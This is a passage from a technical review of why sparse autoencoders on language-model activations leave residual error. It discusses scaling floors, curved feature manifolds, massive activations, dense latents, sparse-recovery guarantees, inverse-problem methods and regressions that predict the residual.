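Nobody can do the same calculation for GPT-4 or GPT-2, because it requires knowing the distribution of the activations.

### What a fitted floor can mean

Structural error goes to zero as n grows, even with k = 1, so it has no permanent floor. B(k) therefore describes a bend in the curve over the widths trained so far.

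A slowly shrinking component produces nearly the same bend. If part of the error falls as n^(−0.04), it drops by only 15 percent when the dictionary is made 64 times wider. A fit over that range would include most of it in the estimated floor.

The formula also describes E_obs, the error of trained SAEs, rather than E*, the best possible error. B(k) therefore includes any encoder mistakes that a wider dictionary does not fix. The handwritten-digit experiment of Costa and colleagues is a likely example. A fit to their standard SAEs alone would have shown a floor that the matching pursuit SAEs, with a different encoder and dictionary, could get below. Recomputing all the codes with a good per-sample solver and refitting the formula would show how much of B(k) comes from inference.

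### Features on curves and surfaces

Curved features are a more specific explanation for slow scaling than noise. For example, the data might be points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, centred on zero. If only one atom can be active at a time, n evenly spaced atoms leave a mean squared residual of about π²/(3n²), or 0.03 with ten atoms. If two can be active, three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart are enough to reconstruct every point exactly.

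SAEs may use many more than three atoms. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on such a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly until dozens of atoms covered the circle. This happens because more atoms lower the sparsity penalty, even though three can already reconstruct every point. A point midway between two of the three atoms needs a total weight of 2, while a point with its own atom needs a weight of only 1.

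Michaud and colleagues worry that SAEs will assign atoms to common curved features instead of rare ordinary ones. In their model, the i-th most common feature occurs with probability proportional to i^(−(1+s)), and an SAE divides its n atoms among the features to minimise the total loss. An ordinary feature needs one atom. If all features are ordinary, the SAE learns the n most common, and the loss falls as n^(−s). The loss on a curved feature falls gradually, as the number of atoms assigned to it raised to the power −β.

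If the exponent β is greater than s, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to n, and the total loss still falls as n^(−s). If β is smaller, the loss falls only as n^(−β), and the share of atoms used to find new features tends to zero. In one simulation with s = 0.5, a single curved feature took up so many atoms that an SAE with 100 million atoms found only 3 million features.

The model assumes that the SAE allocates its atoms optimally, so better training would not help, because the best dictionary for this loss misses common ordinary features. But the loss includes the sparsity penalty, so a dictionary that is optimal for it need not have the lowest residual at a fixed k. On a circle with k = 2, for example, atoms after the third do not reduce the residual.

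It is unclear whether real SAEs are in this situation, because nobody knows either exponent for a language model. Encouragingly, Michaud and colleagues found that when the points varied in distance from zero as well as in direction, the SAEs did not cover the surface with atoms, and the loss levelled off early. They think real features may have this shape.

### Floors at different layers

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect of curvature in real models. They fitted scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They also estimated the curvature and intrinsic dimension (the number of directions in which one can move locally) of each layer's activations.

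Both properties should affect the reconstruction error. Suppose activations lie on a curved surface of intrinsic dimension m, with n atoms spread across it. The distance between neighbouring atoms is then proportional to n^(−1/m). If the code combines m + 1 neighbouring atoms, it reconstructs points on the flat patch between them. The surface bends away from that patch by an amount proportional to the curvature times the squared distance between atoms, so the squared residual is proportional to the squared curvature times n^(−4/m). For m = 20, reducing the squared residual tenfold takes 100,000 times as many atoms.

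Curvature increases this error at every finite width, but it doesn't stop the error from approaching zero as the atoms become denser, because the patches shrink and the bending within each patch shrinks with them. In an appendix, Zaher and colleagues mistakenly argue that the error persists even with infinitely many atoms if k is less than m + m(m+1)/2, the number of directions that the surface and its bending can occupy. Their main text makes the weaker claim that extra width reduces the error only slowly over the range of widths people can train, and the calculation above supports that.

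Most layers had SAEs of only two widths, too few to fit a floor, but six layers, three in each model, had up to seven. In both models, the fitted floors had the same order as the layers' curvature and intrinsic dimension. A random order would match in both models about 3 percent of the time, so the result is suggestive but far from conclusive.

The fitted exponents also depend heavily on whether the formula has a floor. At the three layers of Gemma 2 2B, the exponents range from 0.12 to 0.23 without a floor and from 0.38 to 0.40 with one. Zaher and colleagues compared the formula with a floor to three alternatives, including a sum of two power laws. It fitted best at five of the six layers after a penalty for extra parameters. This is some evidence for a bend, but a curve that fits well over seven widths can still be wrong outside that range.

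Some of the bend probably comes from undertraining, which adds dictionary error to wide dictionaries and so flattens the curve. Google DeepMind trained the Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to about 16,000 atoms on 4 billion tokens, and those with a million atoms on 16 billion. By the rule that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4, the largest would have needed about 60 billion tokens to converge.

The wider dictionaries can be worse than they need to be. At the first two layers of Gemma 2 9B, the SAE with about 128,000 atoms had a higher error than the one with 16,000 at k = 50. Structural error can never increase with n, since a wider dictionary could contain the narrower one. Zaher and colleagues removed such points before fitting, along with others that did not follow a smooth trend. At the six layers with several widths, the filters dropped 19 of 212 points, mostly from the two largest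 sizes. Removing them makes sense for fitting the formula, but some of the remaining points may also have a higher error than their dictionary size requires.

A synthetic experiment avoids the problem of uneven training by using the same stopping rule for every SAE. Zaher and colleagues generated 150 surfaces in 128 dimensions, choosing curvature and intrinsic dimension separately, and trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 and 256 to 4,096 atoms. For surfaces of at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82 percent of the variation in how fast error fell with width, while curvature alone explained 9 percent. For the error at the largest width, curvature explained 51 percent of the variation and intrinsic dimension 23 percent. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

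The flat surfaces had at most 16 dimensions, so 32 active atoms could span them. The results on these surfaces show that training works when the problem is easy. On curved surfaces, the encoder also has to switch atoms correctly from patch to patch, which one linear map and a threshold may do badly. The experiment establishes that curvature makes reconstruction harder for an SAE, but a better solver might remove part of that difficulty.

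The results from real layers have the same ambiguity, because all the width exponents come from the SAEs' own encoders. When Zaher and colleagues predicted the exponents of held-out blocks of layers, curvature and intrinsic dimension together explained 83 percent of the variation in the 2B model and 96 percent in the 9B model. Formulas based on a layer's depth did much worse, so geometry is not just a stand-in for depth. Zaher and colleagues also report that the part of the residual that Engels and colleagues could not predict linearly from the activation stayed roughly constant over a tenfold range of widths in the middle layers of the same models.

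### One component that hides the rest

A dominant component, by contrast, can make the FVU look far better than it should. Language models often produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, usually including the first. These serve as attention sinks, which attention heads attend to when no other token is useful. They can also put almost all of a layer's variance along its first principal component (PC1), the direction with the most variance.

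Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, split the FVU into a part along PC1 and a part outside it, which they call content. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then

FVU = w × FVU along PC1 + (1 − w) × FVU of content

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost exactly, so the FVU of content is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported FVU, where w is PC1's share of the total variance. In the middle layer of GPT-2, w = 0.97, so a reported FVU of 0.004 corresponds to about 0.13 for content. The most extreme case was Qwen-2.5-7B, where SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the content unexplained.

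Gao and colleagues largely avoid this problem by scaling every activation to length one before training. For one of their GPT-2 dictionaries, the FVU of content is 10.9 times the total FVU in the original units but 1.03 times in the scaled units. The ratio is also close to 1 for the original Gemma Scope, so PC1 probably does not explain the floors in *The Geometric Wall*. For unfiltered Qwen Scope dictionaries, the median ratio is 98.8, but it falls to about 1.03 when the tokens with extreme values, about 0.8 percent of the total, are left out.

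TopK SAEs usually represent PC1 by combining many atoms that each point partly along it and whose other components cancel out, although a single atom pointing along PC1 would be enough. On tokens with massive activations, SAEs on three of the models used about 63 of their 64 active atoms this way. Different random seeds produced different combinations, so in GPT-2 an average of 47 of the 50 atoms whose removal degraded the model most had no match in another run.

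Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove PC1 from each activation, train the SAE on what is left and add PC1 back to the reconstruction. This lowered the FVU of content by 33.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8 to 4.9 percent in the other models. The method uses one more number per activation than a normal SAE, so they also tested it with 63 active atoms instead of 64. The improvement in Qwen was almost the same, and three other models showed 68 to 80 percent of their original improvement.

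When the budgets are equal, the improved version is also a sparse decomposition, with PC1 as an extra atom that can take either sign. A dictionary with one or two more atoms could therefore have produced the lower error. So about a third of Qwen's content error was dictionary or inference error, although it looked like a limit on what 64 active atoms could do.

Getting an SAE to learn that dictionary is harder. When Delisle and Tan started training on GPT-2 with one atom along PC1, the SAE no longer needed the cancelling combinations, but the FVU of content rose from 0.149 to 0.165. Adding a small penalty on total weight raised the share of the 50 most important atoms that matched between seeds from 6 to 95 percent, but left the error almost unchanged. Making atoms more stable therefore does not necessarily reduce the residual.

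The standard SAEs left 12 to 33 percent of content variance unexplained, and the remedy barely changed this in models other than Qwen. These SAEs probably have a good deal of dictionary error, because they had only four times as many atoms as dimensions and trained on only 5 million tokens, so it would be premature to call the remainder structural.

### The dispute over dense latents

Many SAEs also learn dense latents, atoms that activate on more than a tenth of all tokens and sometimes on half. These latents may reflect dense structure in the activations, or they may result from a training failure, which would count as dictionary error.

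Gao and colleagues suspected that dense atoms were a failure. In GPT-2 small, they often found these atoms in pairs that pointed in nearly opposite directions, and the less active atom of each pair looked meaningless. They guessed that it cancelled the other's errors. In 2025, Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith added a penalty to the SAE loss to remove atoms that are active too often.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested where these atoms come from. They took an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense atoms from the activations, and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had very few dense atoms. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary atoms, the new SAE learned dense atoms again. The results were similar with 16,384 and 32,768 atoms, and longer training did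 not reduce the number of dense atoms.

In this account, the two atoms of an opposite pair represent the two signs of one quantity. Checking whether they are active together would help distinguish the theories, since an atom can only cancel its partner's errors when both are active. For some pairs in the middle layers, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues saw activity switch from one atom to the other when the topic of the text changed, which fits a signed quantity better than cancellation.

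Several groups of dense atoms also have identifiable roles. Some track a token's position in the sentence, paragraph or whole text. Others, in the last layers, promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Removing one pair of dense atoms lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, making them more confident. Freezing the model's final normalisation step mostly eliminated this effect.

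One group of directions seems to change meaning with the context. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues pushed activations along these directions and asked a language model which of two paired concepts the resulting text resembled. The model's judgment was inconclusive in 2 to 5 percent of cases when it was given examples of the concepts from the same context, and in 53 to 80 percent when the examples came from other contexts. If such a direction stands for whatever the current topic is, no fixed label for its atom will be right, however well the atom reconstructs the activation.

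The retraining experiment is good evidence that dense atoms depend on something in the activations, but weaker evidence that each one is a real feature. Many sparse features that share a subspace could produce the same result, and Sun, Stolfo and colleagues think some dense atoms are noisy mixtures of such features. They explain fewer than half of the dense atoms. They also point out that when several dense quantities are nearly always present together, an SAE's atoms can span the right subspace but point in the wrong directions.

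A penalty against dense atoms is therefore risky. If the dense structure is real, it stays in the activations, and the penalty pushes it into the residual, where it will look like structural error, or spreads it over more atoms.

### A separate channel for dense structure

The alternative is to let the decomposition have a dense part:

x̂ = Dz + UUᵀx + b

U has r orthonormal columns, and the middle term copies the activation's components along them without any sparsity. The sparse code then doesn't need to use its active atoms on structure that is nearly always present. Delisle and Tan's method has this form with r = 1.

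A side channel of r dense components reduces the residual almost automatically. When r equals the activation dimension d, the channel copies the whole activation and the decomposition is uninformative. A fair test keeps the total number of components fixed by comparing k active atoms with k − r active atoms plus the r dense components, as in the comparison of 64 atoms with 63 atoms plus PC1. If the version with the channel has a lower error, dense structure was using up active atoms inefficiently. Synthetic data with a planted dense component can show whether the channel captures that component.

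The top principal components are the easiest choice for U, but a channel built from them would remove a dominant direction and leave most of the dense atoms in place. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that only one pair of dense atoms lay mostly along the first principal component, and that the others were not concentrated in the top five.

Whitening, which rescales the activations so that every principal component has a similar variance, is another way to stop a dominant direction from controlling training. On Qwen-2.5-7B, with 64 coefficients in total, Delisle and Tan found that whitening cut content error by 39.4 percent, slightly more than the 37.6 percent from removing PC1. But total error rose to 2.4 times that of the standard SAE, because whitening reduces the training penalty for reconstructing PC1 poorly. The choice between whitening and removing PC1 depends on whether the user needs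 to put the reconstruction back into the model.

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, also use a low-rank component but put it in the language model. They leave a trained SAE unchanged and fine-tune the model around it with small low-rank changes to the model's weights. This closes 30 to 55 percent of the gap in prediction loss that inserting the SAE causes. The SAE's errors harm the fine-tuned model's predictions less, which is useful in practice, but the smaller gap doesn't show whether the original activations had dense structure that the dictionary missed.

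## How errors in the data and the dictionary pass into the code

Researchers read the active atoms as a description of what the network represents, so they care about errors in the code z as well as the residual. For the same amount of reconstruction error, the code can be almost right or completely wrong, depending on the source of the error and how the atoms overlap.

Finding z from x is an inverse problem: inferring causes from indirect measurements of their effects. Kaipio and Somersalo (2005), in *Statistical and Computational Inverse Problems*, give the example of inferring the temperature inside a furnace from ultrasound echoes. Inferring causes is often unstable, even though calculating effects from causes is usually stable. For example, heat spreading through a material smooths out fine detail, so very different starting temperatures can lead to final temperatures that agree within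 measurement accuracy. In a sparse decomposition, the causes are the weights in z, and calculating their effects means multiplying D by z.

### Dictionary error as noise

Suppose the activations really do come from a true dictionary D*, so that x = D*z + e. Here z is the true code, and e is whatever D*z does not reproduce, such as curved features or a dense part. If the learned dictionary is D = D* + Δ, replacing D* with D − Δ gives

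x = Dz + (e − Δz)

Coding x with the learned dictionary D is therefore the same problem as if D were correct and the activation contained the noise e − Δz. Each column of Δ is the error in one atom. A feature with no atom has no column in Δ, so its whole contribution belongs in e.

Herman and Strohmer (2009), in *General Deviants*, analysed this situation in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. They note that the extra term is harder to handle than ordinary noise because it is correlated with the signal. For example, doubling every weight in z doubles Δz. The same error also recurs whenever a given feature appears, so collecting more activations does not average it away.

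For example, take two perpendicular features along (1, 0) and (0, 1). The learned dictionary has the correct atom for (0, 1), but its atom for (1, 0) is (0.8, −0.6). When only the feature (1, 0) is active, at strength 5, the activation is (5, 0). The true code puts 5 on the misdirected atom and nothing on the other, which leaves a residual of (1, 3), with length 3.16. A solver can reconstruct the activation exactly with weights of 6.25 and 3.75, but this makes the atom for (0, 1) active although its feature is absent. This will happen, in the same proportion, whenever the feature (1, 0) appears alone, and anyone reading the codes would conclude that the two features occur together.

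Δz grows faster with the number of active atoms when their errors point in the same direction. Suppose 32 perpendicular features are active at strength 1, and each learned atom has a cosine of 0.9 with its feature. If the atoms tilt in unrelated directions, Δz has a squared length of 6.4, a fifth of the activation's 32. If they all tilt towards the same extra direction, the errors add up and the squared length is about 195, about six times the activation's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a shared tilt in their toy model when they set L0 too low, with four atoms all picking up some of the same fifth feature.

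### From noise to errors in the code

How much of this noise reaches the code depends on the restricted isometry property. A dictionary has this property at order s, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most s active atoms. The smallest such δ, written δₛ, is zero when any s atoms are perpendicular. The relevant order is 2k, because the difference between two k-sparse codes can have up to 2k nonzero weights. If δ₂ₖ is small, codes that are far apart produce activations that are far apart. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use this property as the condition under which a per-sample solver can recover an SAE's codes.

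The stable recovery bound applies to a solver that chooses the code ẑ with the smallest total weight among all those that reconstruct x to within a distance η. This η must be at least the length of the noise e − Δz. Emmanuel Candès proved that if δ₂ₖ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.414, then

‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ C₀‖z − zₖ‖₁/√k + C₁η

where zₖ keeps the k largest weights of z and sets the rest to zero. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, had used the same kind of argument for earlier bounds. Both ẑ and z reconstruct x to within η, so D(ẑ − z) has a length of at most 2η. The solver also minimises total weight, so any weight that ẑ adds outside the true support must come with at least as large a reduction inside it. This keeps ẑ − z close to sparse. Since D cannot shrink a sparse vector very much, ẑ − z must be short.

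The tail term, C₀‖z − zₖ‖₁/√k, covers features that are active but not among the k strongest. It is one way for structural error to reach the code, and it can be large even when the tail contributes little to the activation. When δ₂ₖ = 0.1, C₀ is 2.75. If k = 32 and another 200 features are each active at a strength of 0.02, the ℓ₂ norm of their weights is only 0.28, but the term allows a code error of up to about 1.9.

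The rest of the structural error enters the noise term C₁η through e, and dictionary error enters it through Δz. Dictionary error can also increase C₀ and C₁, because misdirected atoms may overlap more than the true ones. Herman and Strohmer calculate the effect for a true dictionary with δ₂ₖ = 0.1. If the most that Δ can stretch a 2k-sparse code is 5 percent of the most that D* can, the learned dictionary's δ₂ₖ can rise to 0.213. In the worst case, C₀ then increases from 2.75 to 4.47, and C₁ from 5.53 to 9.06.

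Their theorem applies only to small errors. Even if the true atoms are perpendicular, every learned atom must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.982 with its true atom, whereas the usual threshold for matching atoms between two SAEs is 0.7. Larger errors do not always make recovery unstable, though. For example, rotating all the atoms together changes every one of them but leaves δ₂ₖ the same.

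Inference error is absent from the stable recovery bound, which assumes that the solver finds the exact minimum. To include it, suppose that the true code and ẑ each have at most k active atoms. Then D(ẑ − z) is the difference between the noise and the residual, so the restricted isometry property gives

‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ (‖x − Dẑ‖ + ‖e − Δz‖)/√(1 − δ₂ₖ)

This bound holds for any method of computing ẑ, including an SAE encoder, as long as δ₂ₖ is below 1. Better inference can reduce the residual ‖x − Dẑ‖ but not the noise. In the two-feature example, the solver's residual is zero, the bound is 5 and the actual code error is 3.95.

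Knowing the true support would not remove the error either. Candes and colleagues, like Herman and Strohmer, compare their solvers with a least-squares fit on the true support, whose error is also about as large as the noise. No solver can be expected to do fundamentally better than that fit, so it is unsurprising that iterative inference on SAE dictionaries did not meaningfully improve recovery for Barin-Pacela and colleagues.

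### Two nearly parallel atoms

A small residual is weak evidence that the code is correct when atoms are nearly parallel. Suppose two atoms of length one have a cosine of 0.95, and an activation equals one of them. If the code uses the other atom with weight 1, the reconstruction changes by √(2 − 2 × 0.95), or 0.32. The code changes by √2, or 1.41, because one weight falls from 1 to 0 and the other rises from 0 to 1. The squared residual is a tenth of the activation's squared length. Many SAEs leave more than that unexplained, so the size of their residuals can't rule out a wrong choice between two such atoms.

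The weights can also be unstable when the support is correct. Suppose both atoms are active at strength 1, and noise shifts the activation by 0.1, about 5 percent of its length. If the noise points along the difference between the atoms, the fitted weights become 1.32 and 0.68, but if it points along their sum, each weight changes by only 0.05. The residual is zero in both cases. Numerical analysts call such a problem ill-conditioned, meaning that small changes in the data can cause large changes in the solution.

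For k = 1, δ₂ₖ equals the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms. The table shows how C₁ and the effect of a swap depend on that cosine.

| Largest cosine | Change in reconstruction after a swap | Change in code | C₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 8.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.10 | 1.41 | 138 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.41 | no bound |

The distance between codes counts every wrong atom as equally wrong, which can exaggerate the harm. If feature splitting has produced two atoms for almost the same thing, confusing them may not matter much. Confusing atoms is serious when they represent things the researcher needs to tell apart.

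### Dictionaries outside the guarantees

Real dictionaries probably fail the condition on δ₂ₖ. Because δ₂ₖ never decreases as k grows, one pair of atoms with a cosine above 0.414 rules out the bound at every k. Feature absorption produces such pairs. In the earlier example, the merged "Labrador" atom has a cosine of 0.71 with the "dog" atom. An older guarantee that Candes and colleagues cite covers noisy activations with at most (1/μ + 1)/4 active atoms, where the coherence μ is the largest cosine between two atoms. At a coherence of 0.95, this limit is about 0.5, so the guarantee does not cover even one active atom.

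Low coherence does not guarantee a small δ. The atoms that all tilt towards one extra direction have a cosine of only 0.19 with each other, but 64 of them together have a δ of about 12, because their shared parts add up when all the atoms are active.

Random directions do better, but in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, a typical set of 2k random atoms satisfies the condition only if k is at most about 13, and requiring it of every set lowers the limit further. SAEs for that model often use 32 or 64 active atoms. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear recovery of a million features, with 100 active, takes about 920 dimensions, using a formula for how the requirement grows with its unknown constant set to 1. The stable recovery bound would require around 5,600 dimensions to hold on even a typical set of random atoms.

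Recovery can still succeed when the condition fails. Herman and Strohmer generated random dictionaries of 512 atoms in 128 dimensions, perturbed them at random and ran the solver with the perturbed version. With ten active atoms, perturbations of 1, 5 and 10 percent caused average code errors of 0.97, 4.9 and 9.7 percent. A typical set of 20 atoms from such a dictionary has a δ of about 0.8, so the bound did not apply, but the average error was still no larger than the perturbation. Random perturbations are a mild test, however, because they rarely line up the way shared tilts do.

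Nobody can compute δ₂ₖ for a dictionary of realistic size. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property*, proved that finding the constant is NP-hard in general, and so is certifying that a dictionary meets a given value. Disproving the property is much easier, since one bad pair or set of atoms is enough. A team can therefore show that the guarantee doesn't cover its dictionary, but will rarely be able to show that it does. Even with a known δ₂ₖ, the bound would need a limit on the length of e − Δz, which depends on a true dictionary that nobody has. For a trained SAE, these theorems identify what the code error depends on but do not provide a usable number.

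### When to stop fitting

If the noise level is known, the discrepancy principle is a standard rule for how closely to fit the data. The fitting stops when the residual is as small as the noise, since a closer fit would be fitting the noise. Morozov's version adjusts the strength of a penalty until the residual's length equals the noise level.

Kaipio and Somersalo demonstrate the danger of fitting data too closely by reconstructing a function from 40 values of its Laplace transform, an integral that smooths out detail. Solving the equations directly gave an answer far from the true function even without added noise, because the problem magnified the computer's rounding errors. With 1 percent noise, they could use only the few best-determined components of the solution, and including a sixth made the estimate oscillate.

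The principle would help with sparse codes too. In the example with two features, orthogonal matching pursuit first puts a weight of 4 on the misdirected atom, which leaves a residual of length 3. Someone who knew the noise had length 3.16 would stop there, with the correct support and a code error of 1. Adding the other atom reduces the residual to zero but raises the code error to 3.95.

For activations, however, the noise level is unknown. A network computes its activations exactly, apart from rounding, so there is no measuring instrument whose accuracy would give the noise level. Both e and Δz are errors of the sparse model. Using the residual of the best available SAE as the noise level would be circular, because that residual also contains inference error. The floor that Gao and colleagues fitted has the same problem. The noise level also varies between activations, because Δz grows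 with the code. A threshold proportional to the length of x would allow for this growth, but one would still have to choose the proportion.

Some rules choose the penalty without knowing the noise level. The L-curve method, for example, plots the size of the solution against the residual for different penalties and chooses the penalty at the corner of the curve. *Regularization of Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2025) explains that a theorem known as Bakushinskii's veto limits all such rules. Becker (2010) states the theorem in *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskiĭ veto*. If the inverse is discontinuous, no rule based on the data alone can guarantee that the solution converges to the truth, in the worst case, as the noise vanishes. Becker also shows that the veto does not fully apply to random noise, and notes that such rules often work remarkably well.

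The veto does not strictly apply to a finite dictionary, because a linear map between finite-dimensional spaces always has a continuous generalised inverse. A team could reasonably look for a corner in its plot of FVU against L0, where extra atoms stop reducing the residual by much. But the team could not tell from the corner whether the remaining residual comes from e, from Δz or from a weak encoder.

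### Testing on data from the same model

Researchers commit an inverse crime when they test a method on synthetic data from the same model that the method uses to interpret the data. Kaipio and Somersalo warn that this makes the problem look easier than it is, because it treats the model as if it were reality. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of imaging the inside of an object from electrical measurements, accepts such a test only as an initial check that the program works. For later tests, it recommends simulating the data with an independent model. If that is impossible, the simulation should at least use a much finer grid that does not simply subdivide the reconstruction grid.

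*AdjointFlow* (2026), a method that reconstructs objects from scattered waves, still follows this practice. It was trained on simulations from an eighth-order numerical scheme and tested on data from fourth- and sixth-order schemes, which differed from the training data by up to 10 percent.

Many synthetic tests of SAEs commit an inverse crime to some degree. They generate activations as exact sparse sums, often with independent features, and then fit exact sparse sums to them. This makes e zero by construction, so good results are not evidence that a method can handle structural error. If the test also supplies the dictionary that generated the data, Δ is zero as well. Such a test is a fair way to evaluate a solver, but it measures only best-case accuracy.

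Such data favors the SAE, so failures on it are more informative than successes. If an SAE cannot recover the features when all its assumptions hold, there is little reason to expect it to do so on real activations. The poor recovery that Barin-Pacela and colleagues found on sparse synthetic data is therefore stronger evidence than a good result would have been.

Wirgin (2004), in *The inverse crime*, defends the practice for a related reason: it can expose problems with more than one solution. One example is locating a mirror from the wave it reflects. Measuring at a single frequency leaves infinitely many possible positions, even with a perfect model and no noise. Measuring at another frequency removes the ambiguity. The activation (4, 0, 3) is similarly ambiguous because it has two exact codes.

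One can avoid the inverse crime by generating data that the fitted model cannot reproduce. The generator might have many more features than the SAE has atoms, or include correlated features, a dense part or curved surfaces like those of Zaher and colleagues. This makes the test harder but not necessarily realistic, since nobody knows how large each departure from sparsity should be. Wirgin points out that tests on real data carry no risk of an inverse crime, because the process that generated the data is unknown. The drawback for activations is that the true codes are unknown too.

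### Treating model error statistically

One can measure the typical size and direction of model error and include it in the noise, instead of trying to avoid it. Kaipio and Somersalo developed this approach for problems whose accurate model is too slow for routine use. They simulate many plausible cases with both the accurate model and a faster approximation, then include the mean and covariance of the differences in the noise model. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *Bayesian Approximation Error Approach*, this has worked for errors from drastically simplified models, unknown boundary conditions and truncated expansions of the unknowns. Truncating an expansion is similar to keeping only the k strongest features.

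In the notation used here, let m be the mean of x − Dz and Γ its covariance, both calculated with the true codes. The solver would then minimise

(x − m − Dz)ᵀ Γ⁻¹ (x − m − Dz) + λ‖z‖₁

Γ is large in directions where the model is often wrong, so errors in those directions count for less. This stops the solver from activating atoms just to fit the dictionary's regular errors.

Schneider and Helin (2026), in *Optimal approximation error approach in Bayesian inverse problems*, prove that this choice of m and Γ gives the best approximation, on average, to the probability of the data given the causes. But the goal in an inverse problem is to find the probability of the causes given the data, and the same choice may not give the best approximation to that. They therefore choose m and Γ to optimise the second approximation directly, which gave more accurate results in their two tests, on X-ray tomography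 and on fluid flow through a porous material.

Calculating m and Γ is difficult for activations because it requires many pairs of an activation and its true code. In tomography, simulations with an accurate model supply such pairs, but no accurate model of activations exists. Using the encoder's codes instead would include the encoder's mistakes in Γ, and the solver would then discount them. Suppose an encoder never activates the atom for a feature that is present at strength 1 in 10 percent of activations. If the other noise has a variance of 0.01 in every direction, the missed feature raises the variance along its atom to 0.10. The solver then gives errors in that direction a tenth of their proper weight, and may miss the feature as well.

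The standard method also uses the same m and Γ for every code, even though Δz depends on which atoms are active and how strongly. A covariance that grows with the active weights would describe dictionary error better. One could estimate this covariance by training several SAEs from different seeds, matching their atoms and using the differences as samples of Δ. But these differences leave out any error that all the runs share, such as feature hedging.

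## What the predictability of the residual shows

Anyone with a trained SAE can compute its residuals and look for patterns that suggest where they come from. Engels and colleagues did this in their paper on "dark matter", their name for the variance that SAEs leave unexplained. They found that a linear function of the activation predicts a large part of the residual, and argued that the predictable and unpredictable parts have different causes. If so, a simple regression could provide some of the information that otherwise requires solvers and newly trained dictionaries.

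### Two regressions

Their main data came from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with SAEs from Gemma Scope. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the model and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, because early tokens are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. They fit the regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000. The revised paper adds other layers, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1.

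One regression predicts the squared length of the residual, ‖r‖², as a weighted sum of the coordinates of x plus a constant. The other predicts the whole residual vector as Bx plus a constant, where B is a d-by-d matrix. R² is the share of variance that a prediction explains on the test activations. For the vector prediction, Engels and colleagues average R² over the d coordinates.

Across the SAEs tested, the R² for predicting the residual from x was 70 to 95 percent for its squared length and 15 to 72 percent for the vector itself. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, it was 86 to 95 percent for the squared length and 30 to 72 percent for the vector. Except in the first few layers, x predicted the residual's length much better than the token's identity, the number of active atoms, the model's loss or the length of x did.

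The vector regression splits the residual into linear error, which is the prediction, and nonlinear error, which is the rest. Dividing each part's variance by the variance of the activations splits the FVU the same way. In wider SAEs the regression predicts a smaller share of the residual, but the residual is also smaller. In the middle layers these effects nearly cancel, so the nonlinear FVU stays almost constant as the dictionary grows at a fixed L0. The nonlinear FVU falls when L0 rises.

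Shi and colleagues quote 0.186 + 2.708n^(−0.317) as the curve fitted to the total FVU at layer 20 for an L0 near 60, where n is the number of atoms. The curve gives a total FVU of 0.31 at 16,384 atoms, where the linear and nonlinear parts were about equal, so the nonlinear FVU was roughly 0.155. At a million atoms, the curve gives 0.22. If the nonlinear part is still 0.155, only 29 percent of the residual is linear.

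These shares are rough because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the average R² over coordinates is not the share of total variance explained. Suppose one coordinate has 99 percent of the residual's variance and an R² of 0.1, while another has the remaining 1 percent and an R² of 0.9. The average R² is 50 percent, but the regression explains only 11 percent of the total variance. This could matter for language models, which do have a few coordinates with extreme values.

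### The same tokens at every width

Engels and colleagues also predicted a large SAE's error on each token by multiplying a smaller SAE's error by a constant. The predictions were good, though less so when the two SAEs differed greatly in width. Larger SAEs therefore mostly have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones, and one can identify those tokens without training the larger SAE. On individual tokens, the linear error shrank with width while the nonlinear error stayed about the same size. Adding the size of the nonlinear error as a predictor reduced the unexplained variance by up to 5 percent.

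Different kinds of decomposition may have large errors on the same tokens. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) compared SAEs with Lorsa, a sparse decomposition of attention layers, on about 10,000 tokens at three layers of Pythia 160M. The lengths of their errors on each token were related, but the comparison used cosine similarity, which is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers. If two unrelated lists each vary by 30 percent around their averages, their cosine similarity is still 0.92.

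Even a strong relationship would not identify the source of the error. A token may be hard to reconstruct because it contains rare features that no dictionary has learned, because its activation lies on a curved surface, or because so many overlapping features are active that encoders select the wrong ones.

### A model of the residual

To explain their results, Engels and colleagues write each activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense part, which could be noise or anything else that a few directions cannot capture. They assume that an SAE learns the most common features, with some mistakes. The residual then has three terms:

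r = missing features + introduced error + dense part

Introduced error is the difference between what the learned features really contribute to x and what the SAE returns for them. It includes wrong weights and wrong supports, which are inference error, and atoms that point slightly the wrong way, which are dictionary error. Missing features are dictionary error if a better dictionary of the same size would have included them, and structural error if n is too small to fit them. So even a perfect estimate of the three terms would not directly give the inference, dictionary and structural errors.

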